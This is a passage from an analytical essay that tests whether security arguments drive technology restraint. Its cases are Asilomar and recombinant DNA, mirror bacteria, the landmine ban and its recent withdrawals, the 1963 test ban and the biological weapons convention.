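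The main idea was to match the precautions to the estimated risk. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, turned this idea into rules. The NIH guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and required weakened strains of bacteria for riskier work. They banned a few kinds of experiment. Institutions that took NIH money had to follow the rules, but compliance was voluntary for private companies.

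The scientists also had self-interested reasons to act. One person who was at Asilomar told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers there warned that others would step in if researchers did not take the lead in being careful. Grace's long case study of the conference also discusses the risk of legal liability and future legislation. Fear of an epidemic and fear of regulators were both reasons for a short pause followed by guidelines, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

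#### What the organisers left out

The Asilomar organisers knew that many participants were worried about biological weapons. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they expected the subject to provoke alarmist overreactions and excluded it from discussion. Their stated reason was that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. The statement accompanying the final declaration mentioned biological warfare only weakly.

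Critics think Asilomar's narrow scope was deliberate and harmful. Biosafety Now's *Spineless Again* quotes the historian Susan Wright, who considers the meeting inherently political. In her view, its purpose was to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary safety controls, so the organisers had to exclude basic questions about military, industrial and medical uses. GMWatch, a campaign group critical of genetic engineering, quotes another historian, Charles Weiner, who wrote that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". Matthew Cobb of the University of Manchester says the organisers deliberately removed the weapons threat from the agenda.

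The Soviet Union sent three well-regarded scientists to Asilomar while proposing secret weapons work with the same techniques, which gives their criticism some support. But a frank discussion there would probably not have stopped a government that was prepared to break a treaty it had signed. The more plausible harm is that American oversight of the research focused on accidents for decades. The US government did not set up an advisory board on the deliberate misuse of biological research until 2004.

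Leaving out the security argument probably made it easier for the organisers to get agreement among people who already cared about laboratory safety. A meeting about weapons would have involved defence ministries, secrecy and arguments about verification, and might not have produced laboratory rules within sixteen months. The omission probably had no effect on those who wanted weapons.

#### The Cambridge council

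In Cambridge, Massachusetts, elected politicians took over the decision from scientists. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments at the second-highest containment level. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings in the summer of 1976, where residents and some Harvard scientists asked what would happen if an organism escaped into a crowded city. The council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, later extended it, and appointed a review board of local residents. After hearing months of testimony, the board recommended that the work go ahead with safeguards somewhat stricter than the NIH's, and the council made those safeguards law in February 1977.

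The argument in Cambridge was about public health and who should decide. A city council has no defence ministry or foreign rival, so this was an easy setting for restraint without a security argument. But the case still shows that people outside science could limit prestigious research before any harm had occurred.

The worldwide pause delayed only some experiments, for about seven months, and the Cambridge halt lasted about as long. Laboratories then had to pay for containment, but the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978 as experience reduced the original fears. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

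Recombinant DNA is therefore a second counterexample to the strict claim, though the restraint required little sacrifice. The feared harms included epidemics, and most researchers observed the limits without an accepted security framing. A defender of the claim can reply that a pause of a few months is weak evidence about whether a government would permanently give up a valuable technology. Asilomar did not restrain the one government known to have seen the technique as a source of military power, so the case does not refute the strategic-technology claim.

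#### Mirror bacteria

In a December 2024 article in *Science*, thirty-eight scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror-image life, proposed a more lasting limit on biological research. They asked researchers not to build mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe. Mirror bacteria would be living cells built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. The scientists warned that the defences of people, animals and plants might not stop such cells, and that the damage could be widespread and irreversible.

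Their main argument concerned health and ecosystems, but they also considered deliberate misuse, which Asilomar's organisers had set aside. Scientists had become more willing to discuss misuse. The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 put biological weapons in the first of five themes, alongside pathogen research, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025).

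In 2026 no treaty deals specifically with mirror bacteria, and the limit rests mainly on the choices of scientists and funders. They have given up very little so far. The warning estimated that the ability to build mirror bacteria was at least a decade away, and it supported continued work on individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines. The limit will face a harder test if somebody is close to building the cells and expects to profit from them.

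### Landmines, 1997 to 2026

Armies use anti-personnel mines to protect positions and slow down infantry. Military planners regarded them as ordinary equipment, and until the 1990s governments mostly discussed limits on them in specialised arms control talks. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began work in 1992, shifted the discussion to the farmers and children who lost limbs on land where the fighting had ended years before. Its members argued that using mines violates principles of humanitarian law that governments already accepted, because a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

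In *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, Petrova (2018) argues that the campaigners moved the question from a closed circle of commanders and arms control diplomats into public debate. Commanders then had to defend the weapon's military value against evidence of the injuries it caused.

The campaign also changed who had to agree. Talks under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons required consensus, and the states that used mines most would accept only modest limits. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed on 3 and 4 December 1997, and the treaty took effect in March 1999. Its members may never use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their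 stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, and cannot attach reservations. The ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines or devices that a soldier sets off by command.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. American negotiators had asked for an exception for mines in Korea, and the other governments refused. Axworthy's process could proceed without a security argument partly because it did not need the consent of the governments most likely to demand one. This approach can work only for treaties that are useful even if the leading military powers don't join.

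The ban still influenced the United States. In *Entrapping Gulliver*, Bower traces how successive administrations refused to sign but gradually accepted the campaigners' description of the problem. They looked for alternative technologies and changed military doctrine and procurement, until the country had effectively abandoned anti-personnel mines. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, notes that American forces operated without them for nearly thirty years. In November and December 2024, the Biden administration announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine, which in the centre's judgment violated the administration's own policy.

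#### Was it a humanitarian argument or a security one?

Petrova argues that campaigners made states' use of force less of a protected security matter while "securitising" particular weapons, and that they replaced the state with human beings as the thing to protect. On her reading, the landmine ban is a success for a different kind of security argument.

The landmine ban does not fit either of the security framings that matter for the three claims. Campaigners wanted to protect individual civilians, not to defend a state against a rival, and nobody said that landmines threatened the human species. Governments responded with an ordinary treaty. Counting the protection of civilians as a security framing would stretch the term as far as the broad reading of the ozone case did.

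Landmines kill and injure thousands of people a year, which is terrible but not a catastrophe on the scale the strict claim covers. The landmine ban bears on the strategic-technology claim, and the important issue is whether the governments that joined thought they were giving up something useful. Petrova rejects the view that states ban only weapons they have no use for. But many members gave up little, because they had no hostile neighbour and no plans to mine their borders.

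Majamaa's *A Small Sacrifice for Security* finds that Finland joined the Mine Ban Treaty despite an overwhelming belief that its defence doctrine depended on landmines, and despite Russia's refusal to take part. Finland became a member in 2012 and destroyed more than a million mines. This looks like a counterexample to the strategic-technology claim, because Finland gave up a weapon that its own defence planners valued.

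Majamaa complicates this by arguing that Finland had a wider idea of security, in which its vital interests depended on a strong and cohesive international community. A defender of the claim could fairly call that a security argument, but it is an argument for being a reliable member of the community of treaty states. It gave Finns no reason to think they could hold their border equally well without mines, so the military question remained open after Finland had settled the diplomatic one.

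#### The withdrawals

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 reopened the debate over the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), issued in March, the four ministers unanimously recommended leaving the treaty. They wrote that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". They also promised to keep protecting civilians under humanitarian law.

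Finland announced the same intention in April. Its parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift*, and the defence minister called mines a defensive weapon especially suited to Finnish terrain. By 20 February 2026 all five countries had left. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that in October the Finnish government was moving to restart domestic production. It plans to build about as many mines as Finland had destroyed.

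Ukraine, which is still a member of the mine ban treaty, says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war. Canada, the United Nations and legal experts reply that the treaty does not allow this. Even a formal withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. The drafters had tried to stop members from leaving when they would most want to use mines, but the five neighbours of Russia that withdrew did so in peacetime, when the treaty allowed it.

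Security framing was only part of the reason Finland first accepted the mine ban and then abandoned it. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a November 2026 study from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, points to political shifts in Finland and the United States and to Finland's demographic and economic conditions, but above all to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war in Ukraine. After seeing how Russia fought, Finnish planners changed their estimate of what mines could do.

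The restraint lasted between about thirteen and twenty-two years in the five countries. Their governments decided that another consideration outweighed the humanitarian argument, which remained as true as before and, judging by the ministers' own assurances, as respectable. In Finland, supporters of the ban had never persuaded the defence establishment that the country could do without the weapon. Better substitutes might have persuaded it, but without them the limit depended on Russia seeming less dangerous than it later did.

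A successful security argument would not necessarily have made the treaty last longer. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019, although governments had justified both on security grounds. A change in the perceived threat can undo an agreement whether or not it was justified that way. But a security argument gives a defence ministry its own reason to stay in a treaty, as long as the ministry still believes the argument.

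Most of the landmine ban has also survived. The treaty has 162 members, and 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, totalling more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Global Rift reports that the number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. However, casualties have been rising again. At least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Norway, which also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, has remained in the treaty, so bordering Russia does not by itself determine whether a country leaves.

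## Was the 1963 test ban a security measure or a health measure?

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Canada could bring governments together for a landmine ban without the United States, Russia or China, but a nuclear test ban was of little use without the countries that were testing. The treaty therefore needed the agreement of rivals in an arms race, two-thirds of the American Senate and, in practice, the American military. If worries about health persuaded them, the treaty is a strong counterexample to the strategic-technology claim, because no government doubted that nuclear weapons were a source of power.

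### From Bikini to baby teeth

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The blast was about twice as powerful as its designers had expected, and the wind blew radioactive debris over people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The fishermen developed severe radiation sickness, and one died. *The Partial Test Ban* (Waldegrave, Vayrynen and colleagues, 1988) traces the first calls for a separate ban on testing to this accident. Until then, governments had discussed tests only as part of much larger schemes for controlling atomic energy or general disarmament. On 2 April the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on tests.

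In Japan, contaminated food spread the fear of fallout. *Political Fallout*, by the historian Toshihiro Higuchi, describes how the authorities checked tuna against the most stringent standards to reassure shoppers, and so found more contaminated fish. A nationwide panic followed, and then an anti-nuclear movement led by housewives.

Fallout is the radioactive debris of a nuclear explosion. Some of it lands near the test site, but the finest dust and gases can spread around the world. One component, strontium-90, behaves chemically like calcium. It settles on pasture, passes into cows' milk and lodges in children's growing bones and teeth, where its radiation can cause cancer.

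Fallout gave the average person worldwide only a fraction of the radiation they received from natural sources, and scientists disagreed about the effects of such small doses. *Thresholds of uncertainty* (Jolly 2004) describes the existence of a threshold, a dose below which radiation is harmless, as one of the controversy's fundamental questions. If there is a threshold, fallout far from the test sites may have hurt nobody. If harm is proportional to dose even at the lowest doses, fallout put nearly everyone at some extra risk. An extra risk of death of 1 in 100,000 is too small for anyone to notice in their own life, but it would mean 30,000 deaths in a world of three billion people. The same measurements could therefore be used to reassure individuals or to raise alarm about the population as a whole.

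The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear weapons work, denied that the tests harmed health. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the commission's internal studies raised doubts about strontium-90 in food. In June 1956 an American and a British scientific committee reached similarly reassuring conclusions about genetic damage but disagreed strongly about cancer from strontium-90. Higuchi argues that this disagreement tied fallout to the test ban, because supporters of arms control could now demand a halt to testing as a precaution. The United States and Britain had also sponsored a United Nations committee, hoping to keep the science separate from the question of a ban, but Japanese and Soviet scientists challenged its reassuring approach. Soviet geneticists had their own reason to stress hereditary damage, since they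 were fighting Lysenkoism, a state-backed doctrine that rejected genetics.

In January 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing, signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Later that year the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and citizens in St Louis, began collecting children's milk teeth to measure the strontium-90 in them. Results published in 1961 showed the amount rising in children born in the early 1950s. Local surveys in Minnesota and Wales found unusually contaminated wheat and milk, and officials had to admit that the science behind their assurances was inadequate.

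Later research gives the protesters some support. Burr and Montford cite a study, completed by two American health agencies in 2001, which tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

### Moratorium and deadlock, 1958 to 1963

President Eisenhower saw public fear of fallout partly as a problem for the country's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told the National Security Council in May 1954, and he thought that accepting a pause in testing could put the Soviet Union in an awkward position. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to go on testing to stay ahead. The Soviet Union increased the pressure in March 1958 by announcing that it would stop its own tests. That autumn the three countries with nuclear weapons began negotiating in Geneva, and by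 November all three had stopped testing.

They had some technical grounds for optimism. A conference of experts had concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, which is much smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. But seismographs could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors might have to visit the site. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over such visits, and the United States would not accept one. Each government saw the visits as a security matter. Eisenhower hoped they would open up Soviet society. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

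One way to avoid the problem was to leave the tests that needed inspection out of the ban. Waldegrave and colleagues recount that the Western governments proposed this several times before the Soviet Union agreed.

| Date | What the Western governments offered to ban | Soviet response |
|---|---|---|
| April 1959 | Atmospheric tests up to an altitude of 50 km | Rejected it as inadequate |
| February 1960 | All tests they could verify, which left out small underground ones | Wanted a pause of four to five years on the small ones too; talks stalled after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane |
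| September 1961 | Atmospheric tests | Carried on testing |
| August 1962 | All tests except underground ones | Rejected it for leaving those out |
| July 1963 | All tests except underground ones | Agreed, after bargaining over other terms |

The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, when the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing. It carried out fifty tests by early November, including one of almost 60 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests in the spring of 1962. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in those two years. Protest against fallout was widespread and well informed by then, but it did not stop either country.

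After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to agreeing on a complete test ban. Khrushchev suggested he could accept two or three inspections a year. The Americans had once asked for twenty and now wanted eight to ten, and President Kennedy was willing to consider as few as five. They never agreed on a number, and Khrushchev withdrew his offer. In a speech on 2 July 1963, he proposed a ban that left out underground tests. American and British negotiators arrived in Moscow that month and settled the text with the Soviets in ten days. In the main bargain, the Americans gave up an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, and the Soviet Union accepted a clause allowing withdrawal.

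The treaty's terms are weak evidence of why governments wanted it, because a government that cared only about verification and one that cared only about health would both have started by banning atmospheric tests. These tests were the easiest to police from abroad, partly because their debris drifted across borders, where other countries could collect it, and the same debris contaminated the milk.

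### A treaty with two purposes?

Historians have mostly treated the test ban as an arms control agreement that fell short. Higuchi argues that it began as an arms control proposal and became a measure both to slow the arms race and to stop radioactive pollution. Part of his evidence is the treaty's preamble, which names general disarmament as the principal aim but also expresses a wish to "put an end to the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances".

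His account of how the limited ban became possible is more persuasive than the preamble, since governments often fill preambles with agreeable statements. By 1959 the public had lost trust in official assurances about fallout. American opponents of arms control responded by developing underground testing, which contained the fallout and allowed the tests to continue. Soviet scientists later developed their own techniques. Each military could then keep working on warheads without polluting the air, which made it easier to give up tests above ground. Without the dispute over fallout, both countries would have had much less reason to develop underground testing.

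Néstor Herran, reviewing Higuchi's book in *Technology and Culture*, called it possibly the most comprehensive analysis of the fallout controversy to date. The introduction to *Roundtable on Toshihiro Higuchi* (Holloway, Dorsey and colleagues, 2024) credits the book with showing the treaty "in a wholly new light", as a response to a global environmental crisis. One can accept both assessments and still doubt that fallout caused the superpowers to sign, and Higuchi does not claim that it did. He grants that the shift from confrontation to coexistence "ultimately paved the way" to the treaty, but argues that this shift does not fully explain why the parties gave the treaty an aim concerned with pollution.

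Burr and Montford, who edited a collection of declassified American documents on the negotiations, give more weight to the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. China worried him most. His advisers thought a test ban would put pressure on the Chinese or at least isolate them, and they considered joint military action with the Soviet Union against the Chinese programme. Soviet leaders feared a West German bomb and had fallen out with China. Averell Harriman, who led the American negotiators, believed Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China.

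This account also has a weakness, because a limited ban left a new nuclear power free to refuse to sign or to develop its bomb through underground tests. Some of Kennedy's advisers knew this and thought the treaty was worth trying anyway. China refused to sign and tested its first bomb in October 1964.

The Soviet Union rejected a ban on all but underground tests in August 1962 and accepted one less than a year later. Fallout was already a serious problem when it refused, since the explosive power of atmospheric tests peaked in 1962. Relations between the superpowers had changed most by the following summer. They had come close to war over Cuba, Kennedy had given a conciliatory speech in June that Khrushchev praised, and the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing had worsened. These changes therefore do more than fallout to explain why the governments signed in 1963, although fallout does more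 to explain why a ban on open-air tests was available to sign.

### What Kennedy told the public and what he told the Senate

Kennedy made the case for the treaty to two audiences within two weeks. On 26 July, in his televised *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kennedy, 1963), he gave four reasons to support it. The treaty could reduce tension and with it the danger of war, free the world from fallout, help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and strengthen American security.

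Fallout was Kennedy's second argument in the speech, and his most personal. He spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones". He conceded that the numbers might look small beside natural hazards, but said "it is not a statistical issue", because the loss of one life or the malformation of one baby should concern everyone. This answered the argument about average doses without requiring him to settle the scientific dispute over a safe threshold for radiation.

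The other three reasons were about security. In places he framed this as humanity's security, saying that both sides had enough nuclear power to destroy the human race several times over. In the fourth reason he framed it as national security, arguing that a country does not always become safer by arming when its adversary is arming too.

Kennedy (1963), *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, sent in writing on 8 August, listed ten considerations. The third, on pollution of the atmosphere, was two sentences long and mentioned neither children nor cancer. Five others dealt with military strength, cheating or the right to withdraw, and another dealt with peace and the arms race. The remaining three were assurances that there were no side agreements, that the treaty did not recognise any new regime and that both political parties had supported its principles.

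In the eighth and longest consideration, Kennedy argued that the treaty would protect the United States better than unlimited testing on both sides. He cited a report for the National Security Council which found that the tests of the previous four years had not substantially changed the strategic balance. Elsewhere in the message he promised to keep the weapons laboratories active, continue underground tests and stay ready to resume atmospheric testing if necessary.

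Kennedy evidently thought that senators needed a different argument from the one he gave parents. But the two statements differed only in emphasis, since security dominated both, and senators could also watch the televised one. The statements are also evidence of what Kennedy expected to persuade people, which may differ from what did persuade them.

Polls suggest that fallout was not the public's main concern either. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) reported on 8 July that 47% of Americans favoured an agreement without conditions and 26% favoured one with conditions, such as inspection. Only 10% gave cutting fallout as their reason, while 16% wanted a way to end tests and 11% wanted to end the risk of atomic war. When Harris asked about Kennedy's decision to resume American tests after the Soviet Union did, 82% approved and only 4% objected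 that tests endangered health.

The question about a treaty concerned an agreement with the Russians, which probably made people think of rivalry. Some of those who simply wanted the tests to end may also have been thinking of fallout. Many people had no firm view. A survey cited in *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty* (Terchek, 1970) found that only about 13% of both men and women opposed the treaty, but 47% of women and 22% of men had no opinion or had not heard of it.

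### The Joint Chiefs' conditions

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, opposed a ban for most of the negotiations. In April 1963 they argued that the United States could achieve or maintain superiority in nuclear weapons only by testing in all environments. Burr and Montford judge that the Chiefs' opposition in Senate hearings would have doomed a treaty.

Allowing underground tests removed one of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's main objections to a test ban. The U.S. State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), which sets out the Chiefs' views for the defence secretary, shows that in June they had considered a comprehensive ban without adequate on-site verification incompatible with national security. They no longer required such verification if the treaty allowed underground tests.

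They still saw disadvantages and risks, but supported the signed treaty on four conditions, known as the safeguards. The government had to run an aggressive programme of underground tests, maintain the weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly and improve its ability to detect other countries' tests.

The administration took these promises seriously. In a top-secret annex to the *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Gilpatric)*, Roswell Gilpatric told Richard Russell, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, about plans for additional underground tests of higher yield. His account of verification was less reassuring than the public one, in which Kennedy told the Senate that the treaty banned only tests "that we ourselves can police". According to Gilpatric, the existing system had a 60 to 90% chance of identifying a five-kiloton test in the lower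 atmosphere over the Soviet Union or China. In the least favourable remote parts of the world, a test had to reach 200 to 500 kilotons for the same chance. He described ways to narrow the gap, including more ground stations and possibly satellites.

Officials also wanted to keep the treaty's limits loose. According to a note of a White House staff meeting in August, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, argued against defining an underground test precisely, since nobody knew what tests the country would need in ten years. He said the success of treaties depended on their "artful interpretation".

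The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. Fifteen supporters would have had to change sides to defeat it. In March, though, when the talks were still about a comprehensive ban, Senator Frank Church had predicted that the Senate would probably refuse a test ban treaty that year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Church Fears Senate Will Reject Agreement*. Fallout was just as dangerous in March, but by September the proposed treaty restricted the military less, because the United States could go on testing underground, and relations with Moscow had improved.

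It is harder to say how many votes the safeguards won. On 29 July, before the Joint Chiefs had testified, NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty* reported that officials expected at least 80 votes. The Chiefs' conditional support may have changed few minds, or the officials may have already assumed that the military would back the treaty.

### Cleaner air and more bombs

By 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had carried out 435 tests in the open environment, with a total yield of about 400 megatons, more than 26,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty then sharply reduced the release of fallout, although France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980. Higuchi points out that no newly declared nuclear country has ever tested in the atmosphere. Some underground tests have leaked radioactive debris across borders, but the governments concerned have mostly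 accepted these leaks as accidents. The treaty did less for people who had lived near the test sites or taken part in the tests. Their governments began to acknowledge their illnesses only in the 1980s and early 1990s.

The treaty had much less effect on weapons than on fallout. The United States and the Soviet Union made underground tests routine and kept developing new warheads. In Higuchi's view, the treaty made the arms race environmentally "sustainable" by hiding its damage underground. Any test ban supporters who had relied on public anger about fallout to restrain the arms race lost much of that leverage when the air became cleaner.

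William Waldegrave, a British minister writing for the treaty's twenty-fifth anniversary, answered the complaint that it was little more than a clean air act. He said that clean air matters and that the treaty's main value was political. It opened a decade of cooperation that included the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first limits on strategic missiles in 1972. His government was defending its own underground tests at the time, so he had reason to be content with a partial ban. Some of the later agreements might have been reached without the test ban, since the fear of war that helped produce it would have remained.

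The treaty therefore removed more of the health harm than of the security danger, but this does not show that health was the stronger motive. The governments stopped the kind of testing they could most easily replace. A complete ban would have done more for security, but it failed because they could not agree on inspections.

The test ban is therefore a poor counterexample to the strategic-technology claim. The health argument helped create the demand for a ban and helped bring about underground testing, which made a limited ban acceptable, but it did not persuade the Joint Chiefs to accept the treaty. The states also gave up only a way of testing a strategic technology, while they kept the technology itself and could still test it underground.

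The stage claim holds up better. The president and the military both treated security as the issue that would decide ratification of the test ban, a treaty that limited work on weapons, whereas the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously twenty-five years later without a security argument. To support the test ban, senators had to believe that stopping some nuclear testing would not leave the country weaker than the Soviet Union, but they did not have to accept that testing threatened the survival of the United States. Kennedy also said that the treaty would make Americans safer, but the Chiefs' conditions were all about limiting the harm it might do to U.S. security.

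The word "only" in the stage claim is more doubtful. The inspection dispute had blocked a comprehensive ban for years before any treaty reached the Senate, and both sides argued about it in terms of security. Khrushchev did not face an independent legislature, and his reasons for accepting in 1963 what he had refused in 1962 seem to have been largely strategic. Security arguments probably mattered as much in Moscow in July as in the Senate in September.

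## Did security arguments produce the bans on biological and chemical weapons?

The test ban let the superpowers keep all their nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further by requiring members to give up a whole class of weapons and destroy their stocks. Defence officials talked about security throughout both debates, but people often treat three different security arguments as one.

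The threat argument is that the weapon endangers a state or the human species. The no-need argument is that a country's own forces can manage without it. The binding argument is that a treaty will prevent rivals from having it. The threat argument is a security framing, and the binding argument depends on one, since a government has little reason to bind a rival whose weapons it does not fear. The no-need argument concerns only military usefulness, so it removes a reason to keep the weapon without making anyone afraid of it.

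### Nixon's decision, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, both lethal and incapacitating, and limit its research to defence. By then, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the country's offensive programme had reached fruition after 25 years of effort.

The programme had become a political problem by then, mostly because of chemical weapons. In March 1968 the Army released a nerve agent from an aircraft during a test at its Dugway site in Utah, and about 6,000 sheep in nearby valleys died or fell ill. The Army at first denied responsibility. In 1969 the public learned that the Army planned to carry old gas weapons across the country by train and dump them at sea. Critics abroad were also objecting to American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

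The document summaries in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, requested the review that spring, asking the National Security Council to look at both programmes immediately. His department was late with its contribution, so Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, extended the deadline to October. Laird also told his staff to stop using the abbreviation "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped two separate programmes together.

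The case for giving up biological weapons began with their military drawbacks. Biological agents take days to make soldiers ill, depend on the weather when sprayed from aircraft, and may spread to the attacker's own side. A country with nuclear weapons already had a faster and more reliable way to deter an enemy or destroy a city. Poorer countries did not, and they could learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who knew Kissinger, argued that the United States was therefore working against its own interests, and that renouncing the weapons would discourage others from wanting them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive programme.

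Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled asking him whether the country should keep a few biological weapons as a deterrent. Nixon answered that it would never use them and would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons. This is the no-need argument. In public he put more weight on the danger, warning of global epidemics and saying that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". This is close to a humanity security framing. Both arguments rely partly on the fact that nobody can control these weapons, which makes them dangerous to humanity and of little military use.

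Nixon's decision about chemical weapons on the same day suggests that public anger did not decide what the government gave up. If it had, chemical weapons should have gone first, because nerve gas had killed the sheep and chemicals were the main subject of the protests. Instead, Nixon renounced only the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals. The United States kept its stockpile so that it could retaliate, and it went on using tear gas and herbicides.

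Moral revulsion does not explain the difference well either. The main treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, condemned both kinds of weapon together, though many people may find disease more disgusting than gas. Officials thought they needed chemical weapons to deter a Soviet chemical attack, and they had no comparable need for biological ones. Public anger helps explain why the subject was on the agenda in 1969, but the argument that biological weapons were unnecessary best explains what the government gave up. It also hoped to discourage other countries, which gave it a reason to give them up openly.

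Toxins, poisons made by living organisms, fell between the categories of biological and chemical weapons. The *New York Times* soon reported that agencies disagreed over how to classify them, and the Pentagon was preparing a paper about the report. Nixon added toxins to the ban in February 1970, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its biological stockpile.

### A treaty without inspectors

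Britain proposed a convention on biological weapons alone in the summer of 1969. The Soviet Union wanted one treaty that also covered chemical weapons, but it accepted a separate biological treaty in 1971, and governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for peaceful or protective purposes.

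The definition depends on purpose because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. Cross, in a 2025 article on biological weapons, distinguishes the payload (the organism or toxin) from the system that spreads it. A government can regrow the payload from a small sample, so an inspector who found no stockpile could not be sure that the country had given up the weapon. The convention has no inspectors. Instead, a member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation.

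An American government that relied on the binding argument would have found this hard to accept. But the United States had already decided to give up biological weapons whatever other countries did, and officials who thought the weapons redundant had less reason to fear cheating. Disagreement over inspections, which had blocked a complete nuclear test ban for years, was therefore much less of an obstacle. The Senate approved the convention unanimously in December 1974. Most of the delay came from a dispute over whether the Geneva Protocol, which senators considered alongside it, covered tear gas and herbicides.

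After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, to expand its secret weapons programme. Biopreparat came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, but President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. Belfield's *Nathan Sears* notes that the Soviet programme is the only biological programme to have approached the capacity of nuclear weapons.

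Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their work better. The American example therefore did not persuade the United States' most important rival. The Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear weapons, so the argument that these made biological weapons unnecessary applied to it as much as to the United States, but its leaders evidently concluded the opposite. Whether a country needs a weapon depends partly on what its officials believe, and those beliefs can differ between countries in similar positions.

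Nathan Sears's dissertation, which follows the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, argues that the great powers came to agree that biological weapons threatened humanity and required extraordinary action. Others' summaries of the dissertation call the case a partial success. The qualification is needed because the period he studies ends when governments signed the convention. Nixon's warning about epidemics supports Sears, but the private reasoning in Washington suggests a weaker agreement, in which the United States thought it could do without the weapons and the Soviet Union went on developing them.

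Governments later tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, but in 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft protocol. According to the National Security Archive, the United States was worried about its defensive research and companies' confidential information. A country can want to bind its rivals and still refuse the necessary inspections because it would be inspected too.

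The Biological Weapons Convention had 190 members after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. Membership is weak evidence of compliance. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a March workshop of American specialists who thought that Russia and North Korea probably have significant stockpiles, though some participants noted the lack of public evidence. The workshop concluded that the convention had been unable to resolve suspicions about its most powerful members.

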